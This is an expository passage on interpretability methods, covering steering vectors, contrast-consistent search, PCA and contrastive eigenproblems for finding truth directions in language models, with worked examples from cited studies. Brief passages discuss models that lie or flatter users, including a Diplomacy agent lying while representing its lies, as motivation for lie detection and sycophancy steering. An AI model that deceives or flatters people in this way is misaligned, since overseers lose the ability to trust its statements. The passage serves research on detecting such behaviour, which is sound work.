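The experiment in which Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 models to label false statements about Spanish words as true was an early test of this kind. Each prompt gave two labelled statements and then a new one to label. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with D₋ for false statements, D₊ for true ones, and D* for false ones after steering. Their measure was

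(D* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋).

If D₋ = −0.6, D₊ = 0.8 and D* = 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79.

Changing the contrast set changed the direction's effect on the model, but sets that gave more accurate probes did not always give larger effects. For the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements to a set about cities raised the effect of the mean difference from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to a set of "larger than" statements lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, even though probes trained on the combined set were more accurate on the Spanish statements.

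One contrast set had nothing to do with truth and contained non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this set did worse than chance on some true–false datasets, but steering with its mean difference had an effect of 0.70, almost as large as that of the truth direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this worked because truth and probability were correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. A direction that reflects a confound can therefore pass a causal test as well as a detection test if the test data contain the same confound.

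### How often steering backfires

Steering can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 times the mean difference and, for each input, fitted a line to the score of the target answer minus the score of the other answer. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs had negative slopes, which means that the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on them.

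Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. They counted any fall in the target answer's relative score, however small, as a move the wrong way. A vector unrelated to the behaviour might well lower that score on about half of all inputs, so a share of 50% suggests that steering had no consistent effect rather than a reversed one.

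Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced their contrast sets so that the target answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No where those were the options. Even so, some datasets were much easier to steer when the target answer was B, and others when it was A. Balancing keeps the letter from dominating the average direction, but that direction can still affect the model more when the target is one letter than when it is the other.

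How well a behaviour could be steered depended more on the dataset than on the model. Datasets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts, the vectors tended to keep working, though usually less well. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

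Braun and colleagues identified two properties of a contrast set that predict success, and a researcher can calculate both before steering anything. One is how closely the individual pair differences agree with their average. Differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) each have a cosine of 0.89 with their average, while (2, 3) and (2, −3) have a cosine of only 0.55. The other, already mentioned, is the separation between positive and negative activations, which they measured along the mean difference as

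d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. In the earlier example with projections of 3 and −1 for positives and 1 and −3 for negatives, the means are 1 and −1, both standard deviations are 2, and d′ is 1. Both pair differences there were (2, 0), so their agreement was perfect even though the groups overlapped. In Braun and colleagues' data, however, the two measures tended to rise and fall together.

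They also built a separate vector for each behaviour from each of seven kinds of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven kinds had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best, but vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Similar steering results therefore don't show that two contrast sets have found the same direction.

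Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, favours the explanation that the failures occur because the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single line, so no fixed vector can suit every input. But a contrast set that evokes the behaviour inconsistently would also produce scattered pair differences, and these experiments can't fully separate the two explanations.

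### Detectors that steer backwards

Poor separation can't explain every failure, because Torop and colleagues found directions that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and computed a mean difference from each head's output. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, but the more of it they added, the less often the model chose wealth-seeking answers. They found such directions for all five concepts in all three models they tested.

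For example, suppose two heads output h₁ and h₂, each of which is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the later layers compute 2h₁ − h₂. The result is then 1 or −1 in the same cases, but raising h₂ alone lowers it. This is consistent with Belrose's theorem, which covers the mean difference of everything the later layers read. Here that difference is (2, 2), and adding it raises the result by 2. The theorem doesn't guarantee that adding only one head's part of the difference will raise the result.

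Torop and colleagues could often identify these directions without generating any text. They steered one head and measured whether the concept's score rose or fell in later heads that also detected the concept. The average change had the correct sign for 82% of 90 directions, half of them inverted. They then applied this test to a popular method that steers many of the best-detecting heads at once. Reversing the direction in heads with negative averages improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. The 90 directions were the strongest examples they could find, so they don't show how common inversion is, but the improvement suggests it's common enough to matter.

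### Small perturbations and error correction

Small pushes often have almost no effect on later layers, as in the example where g stays at zero until the sum passes 5. One proposed explanation is that a network that computes with concepts in shared dimensions (superposition) would need to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the concepts themselves. If so, it should be more sensitive to a push along one concept's direction than to an equal push along a mixture of several.

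In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction with 33 directions from contrast pairs, covering 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They rotated the activation a towards a direction d without changing its length:

a(θ) = cos θ a + sin θ ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. Rotating (5, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (4.33, 2.5), which still has length 5. They made the change at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the network had moved by more than a set threshold.

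For 318 pairs of nearly perpendicular directions, they repeated this with mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the components of the push along the two directions when the response reaches the threshold, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone. They fitted the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If the exponent p is 2, the curve is a circle and mixtures work as well as pure directions. If p is larger, mixtures need a stronger push than pure directions. The contrast directions had a median p of 2.30 and a mean of 2.42, while random directions, principal components and averaged differences between unrelated texts all had means between 2.03 and 2.05. Contrast directions from five other models also had p above 2. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrast directions towards random ones, p fell to about 2.

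The difference is consistent but small. An even mixture of two directions requires a push √2 × 2^(−1/p) times as large as a pure direction does, or 1.05 times as large at p = 2.3. The true effect may be larger, because directions from contrast sets are approximations. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8.

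The result suggests that contrast sets find directions the model is especially sensitive to, which a detection test can't show. It is weaker evidence for error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that the resistance to small pushes could instead come from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the usual region. Preliminary searches for directions with the largest exponent p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p doesn't identify a concept. It helps to run causal tests at several strengths, because a weak push can have little effect even along a direction the model uses.

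### What a successful steering test leaves open

A vector that combines several concepts can pass a test that measures only one of them. Luo and colleagues checked their anti-sycophancy directions for this with 64 facts, presenting each once with a user who had it wrong and once with a user who had it right. They tested two models and scored the choice between answers in two ways. In all four combinations, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, the result a sycophancy study would normally report. In three of the four, it also made the model do worse when the user was right. Those vectors seem to have made the model disagree with the user whether or not the user was right.

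The outcome also depended on the form of the answer. The only combination that passed was for Qwen3-14B. But in written answers rated by three people, steering raised Qwen's rate of correct facts by less than 2 percentage points when the user was wrong. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had failed with both scoring methods, yet steering raised its rate by 17 points when the user was wrong and didn't lower it when the user was right. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human ratings to replace them.

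Steering can also push a model into states that no text would produce. In the table above, the text with the concept has a projection of 4.8 on v. Steering the other text with α = 5 raises its projection from 2.2 to 7.2, so the resulting score of 5 may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. With α = 2.6, the projection rises only to 4.8 and g rises to 1.64, which is better evidence. But the steered activation is still (2.56, 4.08), while the text with the concept has (4, 3). Even when the projection is within its usual range, its combination with the rest of the activation may never occur in ordinary text.

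## Finding a direction from contrast pairs without labels

All the directions tested so far came from labelled examples, but for some questions nobody can label the examples reliably. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written. The five people were right about 60% of the time, while a language model trained on the correct answers was right 80% of the time. A probe trained on the people's answers would have learned some of their mistakes.

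A researcher may also want to find what the model represents as true, which can differ from both the labels and the model's output. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters miss. Such a model could still represent the truth internally, because doing so helps with many tasks. The paper's example is an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying. The agent might learn to lie convincingly while still representing which of its statements are lies.

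### How contrast-consistent search works

Instead of labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the fact that a clear yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", without needing to know which is right. Other pairs of exclusive answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each.

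The two activations differ in both the truth of the answer and the answer word, and the difference due to the word is often larger. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the word and the second represents truth. "Are cats mammals?" might give (5, 1) with "Yes" and (−5, −1) with "No", while "Is the Sun a planet?" gives (5, −1) with "Yes" and (−5, 1) with "No". A probe that used only the first number would consistently give the two answers to each question opposite labels, but it would be useless for detecting truth because it would call every "Yes" true and every "No" false.

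Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately. They subtract the average "Yes" activation, here (5, 0), from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation, (−5, 0), from every "No" activation. This leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the cats, and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the Sun, so the activations now differ only by truth. They also rescale the activations, but this matters less.

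The subtraction works here because "Yes" is right for one question and wrong for the other. If "Yes" were right for both, the average "Yes" activation would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would also remove the information about truth. Burns and colleagues balanced the right answers in each dataset, which requires labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the balance of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected from the arithmetic. But when all were incorrect, it did about as well as with balanced data or better, which the arithmetic doesn't explain.

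The next step is to fit a probe, p = σ(θᵀh + b), which has the same form as logistic regression. Let p⁺ be the probability it gives to the "Yes" text being true and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text. CCS chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

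| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Either term alone has a useless solution. A probe can minimize the consistency term by outputting 0.5 for every input, or the confidence term by outputting 0 for every input. Burns and colleagues fitted the probe from ten random starting points and kept the fit with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

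The confidence loss also penalises a probe for giving an intermediate score to a question that has no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A result of 50% would mean the scores for both were equally spread out. CCS and every other method tested without labels for the task itself stayed below 60%, so the scores for opinions were nearly as extreme as those for maths.

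To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so CCS answers "Yes".

### Deciding which side is true

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so the method can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both as given and with every answer flipped, then reported the higher accuracy. Choosing the higher one uses the labels and slightly favours the method, since random guesses on 400 questions would average about 52% rather than 50%.

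They also describe how to determine the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Cats are fish" on opposite sides. One of the two must be false, so the statement that both are true is also false, and whichever side the probe puts it on is the false side. This works only if the model evaluates combined statements and the probe can detect the result. In practice, it would be simpler to determine the sign with a few questions whose answers are known.

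### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging reviews, answering questions and choosing the likelier ending of a story. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five language models, all from 2022 or earlier. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after adjusting the threshold so that each answer came up equally often. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

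Individual models varied widely around this average. CCS beat the adjusted direct answers by almost 13 percentage points for T5 but was 2 points worse for RoBERTa. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

Some evidence suggests, but does not establish, that CCS can recover something other than the model's output. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models at all. CCS lost accuracy when it used activations from UnifiedQA's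 decoder, which writes the answer, instead of its encoder, which processes the question.

CCS directions can fail after a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CCS 100 times on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In 70 runs, which they needed labels to identify, the direction classified at least 90% of unseen factual questions correctly. After a long role-play conversation, many of these 70 directions did worse than chance, even on general factual questions unrelated to the conversation. Directions from logistic regression on labelled data mostly kept working on general facts, though they also reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

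CCS can be used for more than factual questions. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applied it to pairs of harmful and safe claims about social groups, adding "Yes" and "No" to each claim. The paper measured how often the probe is inconsistent by adding the probability that it accepts both claims to the probability that it rejects both. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.92 to the safe claim and 0.14 to the harmful one, the result is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the result is 0.77.

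In some of these pairs, the claims differed only by the word "not". As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had separated the original claims well, as expected if the probe had responded to the negation and not just to an extra word.

A later method by Wen and colleagues starts from unlabelled questions and searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. The labels must obey simple logical rules and be mutually predictable, meaning that the model can guess each label from all the others. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct answers for maths solutions and common misconceptions, and it reached 80% on the blog posts. The method failed completely when the correct answer depended on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the unlabelled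 data or the task description indicated that preference.

### PCA does almost as well

The consistency and confidence losses contribute little to the accuracy of CCS. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation for each question and ran PCA on the differences. The sign of the projection on the top component gave the right answer 70.1% of the time. That is about 98% of the accuracy of CCS, or 95% if both are measured from the 50% that guessing would give. A third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, reached 70.2%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the contrast pairs and the normalisation, which all three methods share. PCA was somewhat more sensitive to the prompt. Its threshold was also fixed at zero while CCS could adjust its own, which may account for part of the remaining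 gap.

The similar results are less surprising when one writes out what PCA maximises. Let a and b be the projections of a pair's two normalised activations on some direction. Averaged over the pairs,

mean (a − b)² = mean a² + mean b² − 2 mean ab.

The first two terms on the right resemble confidence because they are large when the projections are far from zero. The last term resembles consistency because it is positive when the two projections have opposite signs. If a = 2 and b = −2 for a pair, the pair contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. If both are 2, it contributes 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Nora Belrose and colleagues.

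PCA on unlabelled pairs avoids the centring problem that affects PCA on labelled pairs. Every difference points from "No" to "Yes", which is towards the truth when the correct answer is "Yes" and away from it otherwise. If each answer is right half the time, the truth component averages to zero, so centring doesn't remove it.

Without centring, PCA on the pair differences finds the same top direction, apart from its overall sign, however the members of each pair are labelled. Vicidomini (2026) proves this in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. Uncentred PCA depends on the differences d only through the sum of the matrices ddᵀ, and swapping the members of a pair changes d to −d, which leaves ddᵀ unchanged.

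Writing the pairs can still require knowing the labels. Burns and colleagues make each pair by joining a question to each of its two possible answers, which doesn't require knowing which is correct. Vicidomini's pairs contrast sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", so whoever wrote them had to know the facts. Vicidomini also used labels to set the direction's sign and measure performance.

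On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's direction for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.938 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.989 for a labelled probe. On 250 pairs from two datasets, with many pairs about obscure facts, it reached only 0.638, compared with 0.841 for the labelled probe. The top direction of the differences can therefore miss much of what the activations contain when the pairs are varied.

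### What the confidence loss really does

Schouten and Bloem investigated why CCS needs both of its losses. The stated purpose of the confidence loss is to rule out the solution in which every probability is 0.5. A linear probe without the constant b can produce that solution if its vector has length zero or points along a direction in which the training activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem blocked the first case by fixing the vector's length at 1 and the second by removing all such directions. If the confidence loss had no other purpose, the consistency loss alone should then have been enough.

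On five datasets where CCS works well, it reached 87 to 100% accuracy in a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. The consistency loss alone reached 60 to 70%, and 58 to 77% with one or both fixes. The confidence loss alone reached 81 to 100%. The experiment used a symmetric version of the confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 1 as well as near 0, so the exact figures might differ for the original.

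The consistency loss alone fails because it is almost automatically low for a direction along which activations vary only slightly. If a pair's projections on such a direction are 0.01 and 0.02, the probabilities are about 0.5025 and 0.505, and the consistency loss is 0.00006. On a real truth direction, the projections might be 2 and −1.5, giving probabilities of 0.88 and 0.18 and a consistency loss of 0.004. This is about 70 times larger, so minimizing the consistency loss favors the meaningless direction. Adding the original confidence loss reverses this, because the confidence loss is 0.25 for the meaningless direction and 0.03 for the real one.

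The confidence loss pushes CCS towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, the vectors found with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while those found with the consistency loss alone were almost orthogonal to the leading principal components. Favouring high-variance directions helps when the intended contrast is among the largest sources of variation, as it often is at the answer token. Otherwise, the probe may find a direction that represents something other than the intended contrast.

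### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be judged relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution and doesn't depend on a random starting point. They take the variation of the pair differences along a direction and subtract the variation of the activations themselves. For a direction v of length 1, the result is

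Σ(a − b)² − Σ(a² + b²) = −2 Σ ab.

Each pair adds to the total if its two members lie on opposite sides of zero and subtracts from it if they lie on the same side. Let X₊ and X₋ be the matrices whose rows are the normalised activations of the first and second members. The best direction is then the top eigenvector of

−(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊),

and its eigenvalue is the total above. Further eigenvectors give the next-best directions at right angles to it.

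PCA can select a different direction from the eigenproblem when the activations vary for reasons unrelated to the contrast. Suppose a pair's projections onto one direction are always 1 and −1, in either order, while its projections onto another direction are unrelated to each other and each have an average square of 9. PCA gives the first direction an average score of 4 per pair and the second 18, so it selects the second. The eigenproblem gives them scores of 2 and 0, so it selects the first.

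A second version of the eigenproblem divides by the variation of the activations instead of subtracting it. Its score is 2 when paired projections are perfect opposites, 1 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are identical, regardless of their size.

In the four-point example from earlier, the "Yes" and "No" activations are (3, 2) and (1, 2) for a question whose answer is "Yes", and (−3, −2) and (−1, −2) for one whose answer is "No". PCA on the differences returns (1, 0), the direction that turns one member of a pair into the other. The ratio version returns (1, −1), the direction that separates true answers from false ones, and the subtraction version returns a similar direction, (0.75, −0.66). The PCA direction still gives the correct answer to both questions, because comparing the two members of a pair cancels their shared topic.

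Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, running CCS from 30 random starting points. The table shows percent accuracy using the activations at the full stop after the answer.

| Dataset | CCS: lowest | CCS: median | CCS: highest | PCA on differences | Eigenproblem (subtraction) | Eigenproblem (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
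| Cities | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 81 | 85 | 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 45 | 57 | 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

Both eigenproblems came within 4 points of the median CCS run's accuracy on every dataset. They are no more accurate than CCS, but their results don't depend on a random starting point. On EntailmentBank, CCS's accuracy ranged from 48% to 94% depending on where it started.

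At the full stop, PCA was close to chance on three datasets that the other methods handled easily. At the answer token, it had reached 94 to 100% accuracy on the same three. The truth direction was still present at the full stop, but other variation had become larger. The second principal component classified cities with 97% accuracy and Amazon reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified comparisons with 94%. So whether PCA performs nearly as well as CCS, as it did in the original experiments, depends on where the researcher takes the activations.

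### What the eigenvalues reveal about a contrast set

The eigenvalues measure how strongly the pairs contrast along each direction, and computing them requires no labels. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Two large eigenvalues suggest two contrasts, and a gradual decline suggests several contrasts or no clear one.

The eigenvalues were consistent with the accuracy results. For Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the others. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread for datasets where CCS's accuracy depended on its starting point. A researcher could therefore notice a problem with a contrast set without labels.

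Such a problem can arise with COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. Each prompt describes an event and asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect. The two texts in a pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2", and the intended contrast is between the right and wrong choices. Using the top eigenvector at the answer token to pick the answer was right only 53% of the time, but two eigenvalues stood out from the rest.

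Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme projections on the top eigenvector and found that it tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the option in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.3. In a prompt about a man cutting into a queue, confronting him scored 2.3 and smiling at him scored −2.9. The unpleasant option is wrong in the first case but right in the second, so a sentiment direction is little help in identifying the right choice. When the options differed little in pleasantness, as in a prompt about a burglary, both scored close to zero.

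The second eigenvector picked the right choice 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs at that token, which reached 68%. The model did represent the intended contrast, but the first eigenvector captured a stronger one, between pleasant and unpleasant events. The two options in a COPA prompt often happen to differ in this way.

The eigenvalues showed only that there were two contrasts. A person had to read the examples to identify the first as sentiment, and Schouten and Bloem didn't test that interpretation separately. Recognising the second as the intended contrast required labels. Looking past the first direction helped to find it, but the eigenproblem wasn't essential, because the second component of ordinary PCA scored 71% on the same data. A single large eigenvalue wouldn't guarantee the intended contrast either, since the one strong contrast might be the wrong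 one. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that CCS can find features other than truth.

Unintended contrasts also dominate in other datasets. Canavan and colleagues used politicians' statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from CCS and from the top principal component matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The same was true of every other method they tried, except those that combined many principal components.

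### Truth and polarity

Negation creates a second contrast that is harder to notice than sentiment. As described earlier, plain statements such as "Paris is in France" give a truth direction along t + g, and negated ones give t − g. Here t represents whether the whole statement is true, and g represents whether it names the correct country. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) argued that truth needs this two-dimensional description. Several later papers call g the polarity direction, which is a little misleading because g represents whether the claim would be true without the word "not", rather than whether that word is present.

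If a researcher mixes plain and negated pairs in equal numbers and runs uncentred PCA on the differences d, the average of ddᵀ is ttᵀ + ggᵀ. If t and g are perpendicular, the top component points along the longer of the two, even if that is g.

Vicidomini observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The top direction from mixed pairs had a cosine of 0.959 with g and only 0.157 with t. The directions from plain and negated statements, t + g and t − g, had a negative cosine (−0.415) at a neighbouring layer, which means that g is longer than t. A direction from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so using plain statements alone would have hidden the problem.

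Which direction is stronger depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the share of truth-related variation along each direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, g accounted for about 38% and t for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers t accounted for more than g. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of truth. By the arithmetic above, unlabelled PCA on mixed pairs would tend to return g in the early layers and t in the later ones.

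When Schouten and Bloem gave their eigenproblem all four versions of each statement, t came first and g second. In Vicidomini's smaller model the order was reversed, so a researcher can't rely on it to identify truth. The researcher could instead tell t and g apart with a few negated statements whose answers are known, since the two agree on every plain statement and disagree on every negated one.

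## Why consistency alone does not single out the intended concept

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) assumes that few properties other than truth behave consistently across a contrast pair. The sentiment direction in COPA is evidence against this. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss rules out no yes-or-no property of the questions.

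### The two theorems

The first theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters. It states that some probe reaches a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and answers every question with h, which is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest.

The proof constructs the probe. For each question, let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

- The consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
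- The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. One of these is always 0, so this loss is 0 too.
- The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h.

The proof does not depend on what the property is. A real CCS probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but it can get arbitrarily close.

The second theorem shows that any probe, however imperfect, can be turned into one that reports any chosen yes-or-no property on every question, with no change in loss. The construction replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the property. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is low only when one of the probabilities is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the symmetric version,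 which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and gives 0.01 both before and after the change.

The probes in these proofs can assign any probability to any text, which a linear probe on activations can't do. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express a given property, or that training would find it. A linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a small training set, but on new questions it can detect only properties that the activations contain. Which of these properties CCS finds in practice therefore depends on its training.

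### Negation and common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already seen CCS reach a low loss without learning to tell true statements from false ones. They used Meta's LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters) and paired simple statements with their negations. At three late layers, the loss was between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was 50 to 57%. At two of these layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, although only about half of each group was true. At the third layer, the probes had learned something else, and their accuracy was 50.2%.

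Normalisation subtracts each group's average, which is supposed to prevent a probe from detecting negation. The two groups then have the same average projection on every direction, so a linear probe could hardly have separated them this cleanly. But the reported probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer, and a nonlinear probe can use whatever other differences remain. Levinstein and Herrmann found similar accuracy with other set-ups, so the nonlinearity may explain how these probes detected negation but not why CCS failed to find truth.

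They also argue that coherence can't separate truth from properties such as "true and commonly believed", because the probability that a statement has such a property and the probability that it lacks it also add up to 1. This example is weaker against CCS, which applies one probe to both a statement and its negation. A little-known truth isn't commonly believed, and its negation isn't true, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give both a probability of 0, resulting in a consistency loss of 1. "Commonly believed" alone is harder to exclude, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

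Training with labels did not reliably single out the intended concept either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements without negation, and the probes were 37 to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts. Adding labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60%.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what unsupervised methods find when the prompts contain a distraction. They compared CCS with PCA on the pair differences and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They used three older models, from 2020 to 2022: T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla-70B. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

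In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended with "positive" or "negative", followed by a random word. The word was "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to chance for all three methods. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead, as did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. T5-11B gave similar but weaker results. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, although some CCS runs still separated the prompts by the random word. This test is extreme because the activation came from the last token, which was the random word.

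A linear probe can learn to report the random word, even though the word is the same in both members of a pair. It can't do this by reading the word directly, because it would then give both members the same probability and the consistency loss would be high. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) attributes the result to the way models represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its average over all "positive" texts is zero, so normalisation doesn't remove it. In every Banana pair it is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and in every Shed pair the signs are reversed. A probe that reads this number is consistent and confident, but its answers depend only on the random word.

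The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ended with "I think it is" followed by "positive" or "negative". The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for this to happen with Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed about five.

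Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word in the sentence about Alice, rather than represent Alice's opinion. Such a match is the same kind of combination as "positive" with "Banana". The prompt also makes Alice's view the natural answer, because it says that everyone copies her.

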